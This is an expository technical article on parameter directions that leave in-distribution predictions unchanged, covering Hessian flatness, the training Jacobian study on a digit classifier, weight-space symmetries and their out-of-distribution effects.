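# Parameter directions that do not affect in-distribution predictions, and their effect out of distribution

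## What it means for a direction in weight space to have no effect on the data

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them until the function's outputs on a set of examples are close to the right answers. Modern networks often have more weights than their training examples can determine, so the weights can change a lot after training while the network's predictions on similar data stay nearly the same. Published results appear to conflict on whether its predictions on other kinds of data also stay the same. The answer affects how far one can trust a network under new conditions, and whether it is safe to delete or ignore weights that seem to have no effect.

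Much of the contradiction goes away once we specify, for each claim, which inputs are unaffected when the weights move, how far the weights move, and how far the test inputs are from the training data.

### Weights, loss and inputs

A network's weights are the coordinates of a point in weight space, which has one dimension per weight. A parameter direction is a unit vector in this space. Moving along it usually changes many weights at once, in fixed proportions.

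The loss is a number that measures how far the outputs on a dataset are from their targets. Its gradient, the vector of first derivatives with respect to the weights, points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest. Gradient descent, the standard way of training, takes many small steps in the opposite direction. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Each of its eigenvectors is a parameter direction, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. A direction is flat if the loss has almost no curvature along it.

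In-distribution (ID) inputs, such as those in an ordinary held-out test set, come from the same distribution as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different distribution. They are called near if they are related to the training data, such as corrupted versions of the same kind of photograph, and far if they resemble no training input, such as white noise.

### The criterion, in two weights

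If we train the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on the input (1, 0) with target 1 and the input (2, 0) with target 2, half the summed squared error is ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(2w₁ − 2)², which simplifies to (5/2)(w₁ − 1)². This loss does not depend on w₂. Its gradient is (5(w₁ − 1), 0), so gradient descent brings w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at its initial value, say 0.5. The Hessian is diag(5, 0), so the loss is curved along w₁ and flat along w₂.

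In general, let J be the parameter-function Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs on a dataset D with respect to its weights. It has one row for each output on each data point. A direction v is null on D when Jv = 0, so a small step along v changes none of the outputs on D. In the two-weight example, the rows of J are (1, 0) and (2, 0), and v = (0, 1).

Let g(x′) be the gradient of the network's output at a new input x′ with respect to the weights. A small step of length ε along v changes that output by about ε times g(x′)·v. The vectors perpendicular to every null direction form the row space of J, which is the set of weighted sums of its rows. So if g(x′) lies in this row space, no null direction has a first-order effect on the output at x′. Otherwise, at least one does.

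For the two-weight function g(x′) is simply the input itself, so the test is easy to apply:

| Input | Change in output per unit of w₂ | w₂ = 0.5 | w₂ = 0 | w₂ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), a training input | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 1.05 | 1 | 0.8 |
| (3, 4) | 4 | 5 | 3 | −5 |

All three networks fit the training data perfectly. They also agree on (3, 0), although that input is larger than any in the training set. They disagree slightly on (1, 0.1), which is very close to a training example, and their outputs on (3, 4) differ even in sign. The networks can disagree when an input has a component in a direction that the training data do not cover, so distance from the data does not by itself determine whether they agree.

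In other models, the effect of a null direction depends on distance from the training data. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026) uses the line f(x) = θ₁x + θ₂ with a single training point, x = 1/3 with target 1. Every pair of weights with θ₁ + 3θ₂ = 3 fits this point, so the null direction is proportional to (3, −1) and changes both weights. Its effect at a new x is proportional to 3x − 1, which is zero at the training point and grows in magnitude linearly with distance from it. For example, the constant function 1 and the line 3x both fit the training point, but at x = 10 they give 1 and 30.

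Miani also makes the criterion quantitative. If a model is linear in its weights and we perturb them randomly along the null directions with unit variance, the variance of the output at x′ equals the squared length of the part of g(x′) outside the row space. In the two-weight example, this variance is 0 for (3, 0) and 16 for (3, 4).

A direction can be null on the training set without being null on a held-out test set. In the two-weight example, every ID input has x₂ = 0, so the direction is null on both. If x₂ were instead nonzero for one ID input in a thousand, and the training sample happened to contain none of those inputs, the direction would still be null on the training set but would change predictions for ID test inputs with nonzero x₂.

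### What decides the position along a null direction

The data do not determine w₂, so plain gradient descent leaves it at its initial value of 0.5. The gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the rows of J, so it has no component along the directions that are null at the current weights. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, make this point for networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Each update stays inside a subspace whose dimension cannot exceed the rank of J on the training set. In a real network this subspace shifts as the weights change, so the argument is only approximate over a whole training run, though it is exact for the two-weight function. The large-scale counterpart of w₂ keeping its 0.5 is the bulk, meaning the directions along which a change to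 the initial weights passes through training almost unaltered.

Weight decay changes this by adding a penalty on the size of the weights to the loss, for example (β/2)(w₁² + w₂²). The Hessian of the penalised loss is diag(5 + β, β), so the flat direction now slopes slightly toward zero, and w₂ goes to zero given enough time. With a small β, w₁ stays close to 1 and the output on (3, 4) is close to 3. The output depends on the penalty having moved w₂ to zero, because the data don't constrain w₂. Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026) draw the same distinction in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks as a Result of Explicit Symmetry Breaking*, where they note that a penalty can give curvature to a direction about which the observations carry no information. A researcher who measures curvature with the penalty included may therefore conclude that the data constrain a direction when only the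 penalty does.

If the right rule ignores x₂, then 3 is the correct output on (3, 4) and weight decay helped, but if the right rule has w₂ = −2, weight decay has led to a wrong answer despite a perfect training score. Both rules fit the two training examples, so the examples can't show which is right. This is called underspecification, which means that many different predictors fit the training data equally well.

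### Symmetry directions and directions that are null only on the data

Some null directions could never matter on any input, because they follow from the way the network is built. Take one hidden ReLU neuron, multiply its incoming weights by 2 and its outgoing weights by ½, and the function is the same as before, for every input that exists. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey these symmetries. A classifier that turns its raw class scores, or logits, into probabilities with the softmax function has another: adding one constant to all the logits leaves the probabilities alone, so one can add the same vector to the last-layer weights of every class. In a transformer, the architecture behind language models, one can multiply the query weights of an attention head by any invertible matrix and compensate in the key weights. For a head with 64-dimensional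 keys that makes 64 × 64 = 4,096 independent directions. (Swapping two neurons also preserves the function, but it is a jump, with no direction to move along.)

Other directions are null only because of what the data happen to contain. In the example, changing w₂ doesn't affect predictions on the training data because its input was always zero during training. The same is true of the weights attached to a pixel that is black in every training image.

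Dead neurons are a less obvious case. Suppose the model is instead f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂·ReLU(x₁ − 5), with w₁ = 1. The ReLU unit is dead on the training data because it outputs zero at both training inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 2. Changing w₂ by any amount therefore has no effect on the training outputs. It also has no effect at x₁ = 4. At x₁ = 8, however, the unit outputs 3, so the model's output is 9.5 if w₂ = 0.5 and 2 if w₂ = −2. Changing the unit's threshold from 5 also leaves the training outputs the same, unless the threshold falls below 2.

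Zhao and colleagues call such transformations data-dependent symmetries, which by definition need not hold for inputs outside the stated batch. They also define a looser kind that preserves only an average over a distribution and need not hold for data from a different one.

Grigsby and colleagues give a way to count both kinds of direction. They define the functional dimension as the highest rank that J can reach on any finite batch of inputs. The number of weights minus the functional dimension is the number of independent directions along which the function stays constant on all inputs, to first order. The functional dimension minus the rank on the training set is the number of further independent directions that are null only on the data. The two-weight function has functional dimension 2 and rank 1 on its training set, so it has no symmetry direction and one direction that is null only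 on the data.

The functional dimension can vary between weight settings of the same architecture. For a ReLU network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output, which has seven weights, Grigsby and colleagues give one setting with functional dimension 5 and another with functional dimension 2. The function has two bends at the first setting and only one at the second, where five of the seven degrees of freedom are redundant for every input.

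In overparameterised networks, directions that are null only on the data can easily outnumber those that are null on every input. Consider a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden ReLU neurons and 10 outputs, trained on 1,000 images. It has 79,510 weights, and J has 10,000 rows, so at least 69,510 independent directions are null on the images. Rescaling the hidden neurons accounts for 100 of them.

Among null directions, only those that are null on the data but not on every input can affect OOD predictions. An exact symmetry leaves the model's output unchanged on every input, so by definition it has no OOD effect. An experiment that finds no OOD effect along some null directions therefore shows less than it seems to if many of those directions were exact or near symmetries.

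### Flat loss, unchanged outputs, unchanged accuracy

Some papers report that moving the weights along a direction does not change the outputs, while others report only that it does not change the loss or the accuracy. If every output on a dataset stays the same, the loss and accuracy on that dataset do too. But the loss or the accuracy can stay the same even when the outputs change.

Two settings of the weights can have the same loss but produce different outputs. In the two-weight example, w₁ = 0.9 and w₁ = 1.1 both give a loss of 0.025, but the outputs on (2, 0) are 1.8 and 2.2. The loss is a sum, so it can stay the same while its terms change. Zhao and colleagues give a starker example. Some self-supervised methods train a linear network with a loss that depends only on the inner products between its output vectors. Rotating all the output vectors together leaves that loss exactly constant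 on every input but generally changes the outputs.

A milder version is common in classification. Suppose a network choosing between two classes favours the correct one by a logit margin of 10. Its cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, is then about 0.00005. Raising the margin to 12 changes the output considerably but lowers the loss by only about 0.00004. The loss is flat here because the network is confident, so its flatness is little evidence that the outputs stayed the same.

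The exact relation between curvature and outputs comes from differentiating the loss twice. The discussion under *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, a post on the geometry of trained networks, works it through. The Hessian is a sum of two matrices:

H = JᵀAJ + Σᵢ rᵢ∇²fᵢ

A is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, rᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the i-th output, and ∇²fᵢ is the curvature of that output as a function of the weights. The term JᵀAJ is the Gauss-Newton matrix. With squared error, A is the identity, and if the network also fits every target exactly, every rᵢ is zero. The Hessian is then JᵀJ, which has the same null directions as J, so flat directions and null directions coincide, as in the diag(5, 0) example. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) makes the same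 point about JᵀJ. When the fit is imperfect, the second term, Σᵢ rᵢ∇²fᵢ, can be nonzero. It can then curve the loss along a direction that is null for the outputs, or cancel the curvature along one that is not.

Unchanged accuracy is an even weaker condition. If the sign of f is the class label and both training inputs are in the positive class, any positive w₁ gives 100% accuracy, including w₁ = 3, where the loss has risen from 0 to 10. So two networks with the same test accuracy need not differ along a null direction, and if their predictions differ on OOD inputs, this alone does not show that a null direction was responsible.

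### Why the length of the step matters

The condition Jv = 0 uses derivatives, so it only describes small changes to the weights. The two-weight function is linear in its weights, so moving any distance along a null direction leaves its predictions on the data unchanged. Neural networks are not linear in their weights, so a large enough move along a null direction can change their predictions on the data.

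Roy and colleagues illustrate the problem with f(x) = w₁·ReLU(w₂x), starting at w₁ = w₂ = 1. The rescalings that preserve the function form the curve w₁w₂ = 1. The tangent to this curve at the starting point runs through the points (1 − s, 1 + s), where the product of the weights is 1 − s². At s = 0.1, the outputs on positive inputs have shrunk by 1%, and at s = 1 the function is zero everywhere. So even when a direction comes from a true symmetry, moving along it in a straight line preserves the function only to first order, and larger steps change the predictions on the training data too.

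Evidence that this happens in practice comes from the Laplace approximation, which estimates a network's uncertainty by drawing random weights around the trained ones, straying furthest where the loss is flattest. Networks sampled this way are known to fit the training data badly. Roy and colleagues attribute much of the failure to long straight steps along null directions. When they added training data without changing the number of weights, which leaves fewer null directions, the misfit shrank. It also disappears when the network is replaced by its linear approximation in the weights, whose training predictions don't change under such steps. *Bayes without Underfitting* (Miani, Roy and Hauberg, 2024) builds on this by sampling only within the null space, in vision transformers with up to 28 million parameters. Its guarantee that training predictions stay the same applies to the linearised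 network.

A long step can also change the output on a new input when the first-order criterion predicts no change. For example, replacing w₂ with w₂² gives the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂²x₂, which we start at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The training outputs stay the same however far w₂ moves. On the input (3, 4), the derivative with respect to w₂ is zero at the start, so g lies in the row space and the criterion predicts no effect. But moving w₂ to 1 changes the output from 3 to 7. A claim that a direction has no effect on OOD inputs is therefore incomplete unless it gives the step length.

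### How flat trained networks are

The two-weight example has one flat direction out of two, and real networks have enormous numbers of them. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) gives the Hessian spectrum of VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters. A large concentration of eigenvalues lies at zero, with a few large ones apart from it, arguably one per class. The paper attributes this concentration to the weights far outnumbering the 50,000 training images. With ten classes, J has at most 500,000 rows, which leaves at least 27.5 million null directions. The spectrum on the test images has the same shape but clearly differs in magnitude, since flatness depends on the dataset as well as the network. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) still treats the large cluster near zero as the standard pattern and traces it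 to a nearby configuration with more symmetry. Kühn and Rosenow have likewise proposed approximate symmetries as the source of the flatness.

Directions with near-zero curvature still have a small effect on the data, and the spectrum seldom has a clear gap between them and the rest. Miani computed Gauss-Newton eigenvalues for trained networks of 15,000 to 300,000 parameters and found that they fall off exponentially, so any cut-off between null and non-null directions is a choice. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) argues that the tiny eigenvalues together hold a non-trivial share of the Hessian's total energy. The effect of a single direction also grows with the length of the step. If the curvature is constant at 0.0001, a step of length 1 raises the loss by only 0.00005, but a step of length 100 raises it by 0.5.

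We also cannot directly infer from the tiny eigenvalues how the outputs change. In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, Papyan (2018) split the Hessian into the two terms given above. The large eigenvalues came from the Gauss-Newton term, but most of the energy in the cluster near zero came from the other term, which depends on the remaining errors and the curvature of the outputs. In such a network, the outputs may well not change to first order along a direction in which the loss curves slightly.

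Measurements are coarser for the largest models. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated Hessian spectra for open language models of up to 100 billion parameters. They approximated the product of the Hessian and a vector by comparing gradients at two nearby settings of the weights. In the low-precision arithmetic common for such models, they put the typical error of one such product at around 0.01, which would be too large to distinguish an exactly null direction from a slightly curved one.

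## The training Jacobian experiment on handwritten digits

The Hessian describes the loss around a single setting of the weights, but training passes through thousands of settings. A more direct test is to change the initial weights slightly, repeat the training exactly, and compare the final weights with those from the original run. If they differ by the same change, training did nothing along that direction. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, computed this for every direction of a small digit classifier. Along about 3,000 of its 4,810 directions, training leaves the change almost unaltered. Moving the trained weights along one of these directions has virtually no effect on predictions for held-out digits, but it changes predictions for white noise and for digits with inverted colours.

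### How curvature turns into a singular value

Once we fix the order of the training examples, training is a function f that takes the initial weights θ₀ to the final weights f(θ₀). For a small change δ to the initial weights,

f(θ₀ + δ) ≈ f(θ₀) + Tδ

Here T is the training Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the initial ones. (The parameter-function Jacobian J is a different matrix, which holds the derivatives of the network's outputs.)

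The singular value decomposition of T gives right singular vectors vᵢ, left singular vectors uᵢ and singular values σᵢ. A small step along vᵢ in the initial weights becomes a step σᵢ times as long along uᵢ in the final weights, so training amplifies changes along vᵢ if σᵢ is above 1 and shrinks them if it is below 1. If σᵢ is exactly 1, the change keeps its length but may point in a different direction, as in a rotation. Training leaves the change intact only if uᵢ and vᵢ are also the same.

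A quadratic loss shows where values of 1 come from. Let L(θ) = ½θᵀHθ, whose gradient is Hθ. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, follows

dθ/dt = −Hθ

Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, the coordinate c of θ satisfies dc/dt = −λc, so c(t) = e^(−λt)c(0). Combining the coordinates gives θ(t) = exp(−Ht)θ₀, so the training Jacobian is T = exp(−Ht), with singular values e^(−λt). A zero eigenvalue of the Hessian gives a singular value of 1, however long training lasts. A positive eigenvalue gives a singular value that falls towards 0, and a negative one, which occurs only if the loss is not convex, gives a singular value above 1.

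In the two-weight example of the previous section, H is diag(5, 0). After time t = 2, the singular values are about 0.00005 and 1. The final w₁ hardly depends on its initial value, and the final w₂ equals its own initial value.

Belrose and Scherlis measure the dimensionality of training by the rank of T − I. For the quadratic loss, this equals the rank of H. Unlike the rank of H, it remains well defined when the Hessian changes during training, as it does in a neural network.

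A singular value near 1 is also weaker evidence of a flat direction than a singular value of exactly 1. Under the formula, a direction with curvature 0.005 has a singular value of 0.99 at t = 2, even though the loss constrains it, and 0.37 at t = 200. With weight decay of strength β, even a flat direction has a singular value of e^(−βt), which goes to 0 over time. A large group of singular values near 1 therefore occurs only if weight decay is absent or too weak to have had much effect during training.

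### The spectrum of a small classifier

The UCI digits dataset contains 8 by 8 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Belrose and Scherlis trained a network with 64 inputs, one hidden layer of 64 neurons and 10 outputs, which has 64 × 64 + 64 + 64 × 10 + 10 = 4,810 weights, counting biases. They trained it for 25 passes through the data, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, and the training loss ended close to zero. SGD estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. They computed T by differentiating through the whole training run. The network had to be small because T has 4,810 × 4,810 entries, about 23 million.

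The singular values fall into three regions. About 500 are well above 1, the largest by orders of magnitude, and Belrose and Scherlis call the span of their directions the chaotic subspace. About 3,000, the bulk, are extremely close to 1. The last 750 or so are below 1, and their directions span the stable subspace, where training partly cancels a change to the initial weights. In the bulk, the left and right singular vectors are nearly identical, so training preserves the direction of a change as well as its length. In the chaotic subspace, the left and right vectors still have a cosine similarity above 0.6, which is very high for vectors with thousands of components.

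These rough sizes add up to 4,250, leaving 560 directions unassigned. In the caption to a later figure, Belrose and Scherlis put the chaotic subspace at about 750 dimensions and the stable one at about 1,000. With a bulk of 3,000, that makes 4,750, so they seem to have included most of the in-between directions in the neighbouring subspaces. They acknowledge that the bulk has no hard boundary.

T describes only the effect of infinitesimal changes to the initial weights, so they also tested its predictions for finite changes. They added steps of length 0.001 to 1,000 along individual singular vectors to the initial weights, trained again, and compared the final weights with the prediction. Along the top singular vector, the prediction began to fail at a step length between 0.1 and 1. For steps longer than 1, most of the change in the final weights was in other directions. Along a randomly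 selected bulk vector, the prediction held over the whole range, and the change in other directions stayed small.

A step of 1,000 is more than a hundred times as long as the network's whole initial weight vector, which has a length of about 8.6 if each connection weight starts with variance 1/64, a common choice for layers with 64 inputs. In some directions, even a change this large does not affect training, because the weights attached to a pixel that is black in every training image receive no gradient, and changing them does not affect the gradient of any other weight. The training Jacobian is then exact at every step length. Along a direction that altered the training outputs even slightly, the result should depart from the Jacobian's linear prediction once the step is long enough. The figure plots one bulk direction, which Belrose and Scherlis describe as representative, and it would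 be useful to know how many of the other 3,000 also follow the linear prediction at a step of 1,000.

### Moving the trained weights

To see whether the bulk affects predictions, Belrose and Scherlis added one singular vector at a time, at its full length of 1, to the trained weights. They did not retrain. They then measured how much the predicted probabilities changed, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For original probabilities pⱼ and new probabilities qⱼ over the ten digits, this is

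D(p‖q) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ)

It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise. They averaged it over the images in each of three datasets. (Their formula uses the right singular vectors, though the left ones are the natural basis for the final weights. In the bulk this makes almost no difference.)

On held-out digits, the in-distribution test, steps along bulk directions had virtually no effect on the predictions, while steps along chaotic and stable directions had a notable effect. On white noise, bulk steps changed the predictions about as much as steps in the other subspaces. On the test digits with inverted colours, bulk steps did not have dramatically less effect than the others.

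The black pixels may explain why inversion is enough. A pixel at the edge of the image that is always black in the original digits is always white in the inverted ones, so all 64 of its weights now feed into the hidden layer at full strength. These pixels correspond to x₂ in the two-weight example, and an inverted digit is an input with a large x₂. The inverted image keeps the shape of the digit but lies well outside the part of input space that the training images cover.

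Saturation can't fully explain the contrast between digits and noise. A confident network's probabilities respond very little to changes in its logits. With two classes, lowering a logit margin from 10 to 9 gives a KL divergence of about 0.00003, while a change from 0 to 1 gives about 0.12, more than three thousand times as much. If the network is confident on digits and hesitant on noise, every direction will look weaker on digits. But saturation alone should scale down all directions alike, and chaotic and stable steps of the same length did change the predictions on the test digits. It therefore doesn't explain why the subspaces differ on digits or why that gap nearly disappears on noise.

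The KL divergence is less informative about whether the network gets worse. If the probabilities for two classes go from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.9, 0.1), the divergence is 0.07 and the answer stays the same, while a change from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6) gives a divergence of 0.08 and flips the answer. A flipped answer isn't necessarily worse, either, since white noise has no correct digit. An inverted 7 presumably still counts as a 7, so accuracy would make sense there, but Belrose and Scherlis report only the change in probabilities. There is also little reason to expect that the network's position along the bulk was good to begin with, because it comes from the random initial weights.

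Both OOD datasets are far from the training data. The experiment does not cover nearer inputs, such as blurred digits or digits in unfamiliar handwriting, whose edge pixels might well stay almost black. It therefore does not show at what point between ordinary digits and inverted ones the bulk begins to affect predictions.

### Null directions at initialisation

The experiment so far finds its directions from the weights. Belrose and Scherlis also looked for them from the outputs, using the parameter-function Jacobian J of an untrained network, with log-probabilities as the outputs. A null direction on a dataset, as defined in the previous section, has a singular value of zero when J is computed on that dataset. On the test digits, J has 597 extremely small singular values, separated from the rest by a sharp drop. On white noise, it has only 65 such values.

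Belrose and Scherlis do not comment on the number 65, but the architecture may explain it. Each output has 64 weights and one bias, and adding the same vector to these parameters for every output leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, which gives 65 independent directions. If this symmetry accounts for the 65, the only directions that are null on white noise are those that are null on every input. It would also suggest that the hidden neurons are not ReLUs, because rescaling 64 ReLU neurons would add another 64 symmetry directions.

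Subtracting 65 from 597 leaves about 532 directions that are null only on the digits. Black pixels are an obvious source, since each one adds 64 such directions and eight would add 512, but the paper gives no breakdown.

The approximate null space for digits overlaps strongly with the bulk. Belrose and Scherlis report that the one for white noise overlaps with the bulk no more than a random subspace would. This is slightly odd, because the 65 symmetry directions should belong to the bulk exactly. The gradient has no component along them, and a shift along them does not change the gradient in any other direction, so training without weight decay preserves the shift exactly. They probably do not show up because the comparison averages over many directions, and 65 shared ones make little difference to the average.

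A bigger discrepancy is that the approximate null space has 600 dimensions, while the bulk has 3,000. Even if the whole approximate null space lies inside the bulk, about 2,400 of the bulk's dimensions are outside that space, so most of the bulk is not null on digits by the strict criterion, at least at initialisation.

In the quadratic case, with squared error and a model linear in its weights, the Hessian is JᵀJ. A direction with singular value s in J therefore has curvature s² and a singular value of e^(−s²t) in the training Jacobian T. A direction with a tenth of the effect on the outputs has a hundredth of the curvature, so at t = 1 a direction with s = 0.1 has a singular value of 0.99 in T, even though s is well above zero. On this account, the bulk contains the null directions plus a larger number of weak ones that 25 passes through the data were too few to change much. The cross-entropy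 loss may add more weak directions, because its curvature shrinks as the network becomes confident.

So the bulk is approximately null. For short steps, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the step length.

### Seeds, labels and images

Belrose and Scherlis repeated the training under different conditions and compared the resulting bulks. They scored the similarity of two subspaces by the mean cosine of the principal angles between them, which is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Even unrelated subspaces overlap if they are large enough. For example, any two 3,000-dimensional subspaces of a 4,810-dimensional space share at least 1,190 dimensions, so their score is at least about 0.4. Belrose and Scherlis therefore compared every score with that of a random subspace of the same size.

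Networks with independent random initial weights have much more similar bulks than chance would produce. Shuffling the training labels mostly preserves the bulk, but replacing the training images with white noise nearly eliminates it, leaving very few singular values close to 1.

This pattern is what one would expect if the bulk reflects which parts of input space the images leave empty. A pixel that is black in every image stays black when the labels or the seed change. In white noise every pixel varies, so almost every weight affects the output. The finding means that the bulk is not specific to one trained network, and that one could in principle estimate much of it from unlabelled images.

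If networks trained from different seeds share roughly the same bulk, and training doesn't change the weights along it, two trained networks differ there by about as much as their initial weights did. With the initialisation assumed earlier, two independent starting points are about 12 units apart overall and roughly 10 units apart along the bulk, which is ten times the step in the KL test. Two such networks can still make similar predictions on digits, since training adjusts the remaining directions to fit, but nothing in training would make their predictions similar on white noise.

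### Training inside a subspace

If the data hardly constrain the bulk, moving the weights only within the bulk should hardly help to fit the data. Belrose and Scherlis tested this by letting SGD move the weights only within a chosen subspace, starting from a random initialisation. They built each subspace from the k singular vectors whose singular values were largest, smallest or closest to 1, and varied k.

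| Subspace | Size in the text | Size in the figure caption | Directions needed for effective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaotic | about 500 | about 750 | about 1,000 |
| Bulk | about 3,000 | not given | about 4,000 |
| Stable | about 750 | about 1,000 | about 300 |

Training in the bulk made no progress until k reached about 4,000, when the subspace included around 1,000 directions outside the bulk. Training in the complement of the bulk worked about as well as unrestricted training. These results agree with the KL test and are partly independent of it, because they show what the directions can do over a whole training run rather than after one step. Every run had 25 passes, so those that progressed slowly in a restricted subspace might have improved further with more time.

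In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) made an earlier and much stronger claim about the dimension of training. They compared the gradient with the subspace spanned by the k eigenvectors of the Hessian with the largest eigenvalues, where k is the number of classes. In fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, nearly the whole gradient moved into this ten-dimensional subspace early in training. The subspace changed little after about the first hundred steps. They argued that following only the part of the gradient in this subspace should lower the loss about as much as following all of it, provided the linear approximation holds.

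Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested that argument and found that it fails. They trained normally until the gradient had aligned with the top subspace. When they then projected each update onto that subspace, the loss stopped falling. When they instead removed the top-subspace component, which made up most of the update's length, the loss fell as fast as under ordinary SGD. The result held for a fully connected network on MNIST, a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a transformer on movie-review sentences, all with training sets of 5,000 examples or fewer. They made the switch well before the end of training, at about 53% training accuracy for the convolutional network, so the result is not limited to behaviour near a minimum.

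Noise from small batches causes the alignment, which vanished when Song and colleagues switched to gradients computed on the full training set and returned when they switched back. They explain it with the loss ½(1000x² + y²). At the point (0.01, 0.5), the gradient is (10, 0.5), which points almost entirely along x, even though the x term contributes only 0.05 to the loss and the y term contributes 0.125. Noise keeps pushing the weights slightly away from x = 0, the minimum along the steep direction. Most of each gradient corrects this, while the lasting progress is along y.

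Several later papers support this. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reproduced both results on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, though training without the top subspace from the start often diverged at larger learning rates. *BSFA* (2025) scaled the two parts of the update separately and found that the part outside the top subspace determines training speed, while the part inside it has little effect on speed but affects stability. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives the step sizes at which each kind of projected update lowers the expected loss.

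Song and colleagues conclude that learning happens in "the bulk", and Belrose and Scherlis find that it cannot happen there, but the two results are compatible because the word refers to different subspaces. For Song and colleagues, the bulk is everything except the top k eigenvectors of the Hessian at the current weights. In the digit classifier, that would be 4,800 of 4,810 dimensions, including at least 1,240 of the 1,250 chaotic and stable dimensions, and a few hundred of those are enough to train the network. Together, the results suggest that training on the digits takes hundreds of the 4,810 dimensions. They also suggest that a direction with a small Hessian eigenvalue can still be important. In the toy loss, for example, the loss is a thousand times flatter along y than along x, but most of what is left to learn is along y.

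### Larger networks and other training recipes

Belrose and Scherlis extended one part of the analysis to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with 61,706 weights. They trained it on MNIST for three passes with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each weight, and used no weight decay or other regularisation. The training Jacobian has 3.8 billion entries, and computing its singular values alone took hundreds of CPU-days. Most of the singular values are very close to 1, as in the smaller network. They had no singular vectors for LeNet-5, so they could not check that changes keep their direction or move the weights along the bulk to test its effect on any input. The OOD result therefore comes from the smaller network, which has 4,810 weights.

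As of October 2026, no one seems to have replicated the experiment or computed a training Jacobian for a larger network. There is better evidence that initial weights leave lasting traces. *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function* (2020) reports that a letter drawn into a network's initial weights was still clearly visible after 1,000 passes through the data. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) reports that, in a network with seven hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, removing the correlations that training introduced into the final weights practically recovers the initial ones.

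Such traces depend on the training recipe. Das and Beneventano (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, varied the overall scale of the initial weights in residual networks on CIFAR-10. With SGD at a low learning rate, test accuracy differed by 26.5 percentage points between scales, although every network fitted more than 99.5% of the training data. Weight decay erased this dependence, as the factor e^(−βt) predicts, and so did the noise of larger steps and adaptive optimisers. A large modern network trained with weight decay for a long time may therefore have a much smaller bulk than the digit classifier, or one whose singular values have fallen below 1.

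Given the 26.5-point difference, whatever survives from the initial weights in these networks matters a great deal for ID accuracy. This does not refute the finding about the bulk, because rescaling all the weights is a long step with components in every subspace. But one cannot assume that a feature of the initial weights is harmless on ID inputs just because training failed to remove it.

It is also unclear how far any linear description of training would hold for deep networks. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network early in training, changed one copy very slightly, and trained both on identical batches. A change equivalent to perturbing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different solutions, with a rise in loss on the straight line between them. The same change later in training had no such effect. A bulk could still exist in these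 networks. A random change to the digit classifier's weights would have about a tenth of its squared length in the 500 chaotic dimensions, and amplification there could separate two copies even if every other component passed through training unchanged. But Kwok and colleagues used random noise and extra gradient steps, which do not isolate any one direction. They also found that wide and shallow networks are more stable. The digit classifier has only one hidden layer, so its linear response up to a step of 1,000 is weak evidence about deep networks.

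Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones in the same experiments, so fine-tuning may be a more promising place to look for a bulk in a large model. Another option is to avoid differentiating through training. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) does this by finding near-null directions from the curvature of the output change around a trained network.

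## Evidence that these directions change little on any input

Steps along the bulk of the digit classifier hardly changed its predictions on held-out digits but did change those on white noise and inverted digits. Other results suggest that such directions have little effect on predictions for any input. The most direct evidence is in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020). They moved trained networks a long way along their flattest directions, saw almost no change on training or test inputs, and concluded that these directions contain no additional information about the function.

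### Counting the directions that the data determine

The effective dimensionality of a Hessian with eigenvalues λᵢ is

N = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + z)

where z is a positive constant. An eigenvalue much larger than z adds about 1 to the sum, and one much smaller adds about 0, so N roughly counts the directions in which the loss is clearly curved. The two-weight example has eigenvalues 5 and 0. With z = 0.1, its effective dimensionality is 0.98.

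The formula has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose that, before seeing any data, we are equally unsure of the weights in every direction, with variance α². In a linear model, if the data give a direction curvature λ, they reduce the variance in that direction to 1/(λ + 1/α²). If we set z = 1/α², then λ/(λ + z) is the fraction of the initial variance that the data have removed, which is zero for a flat direction (λ = 0).

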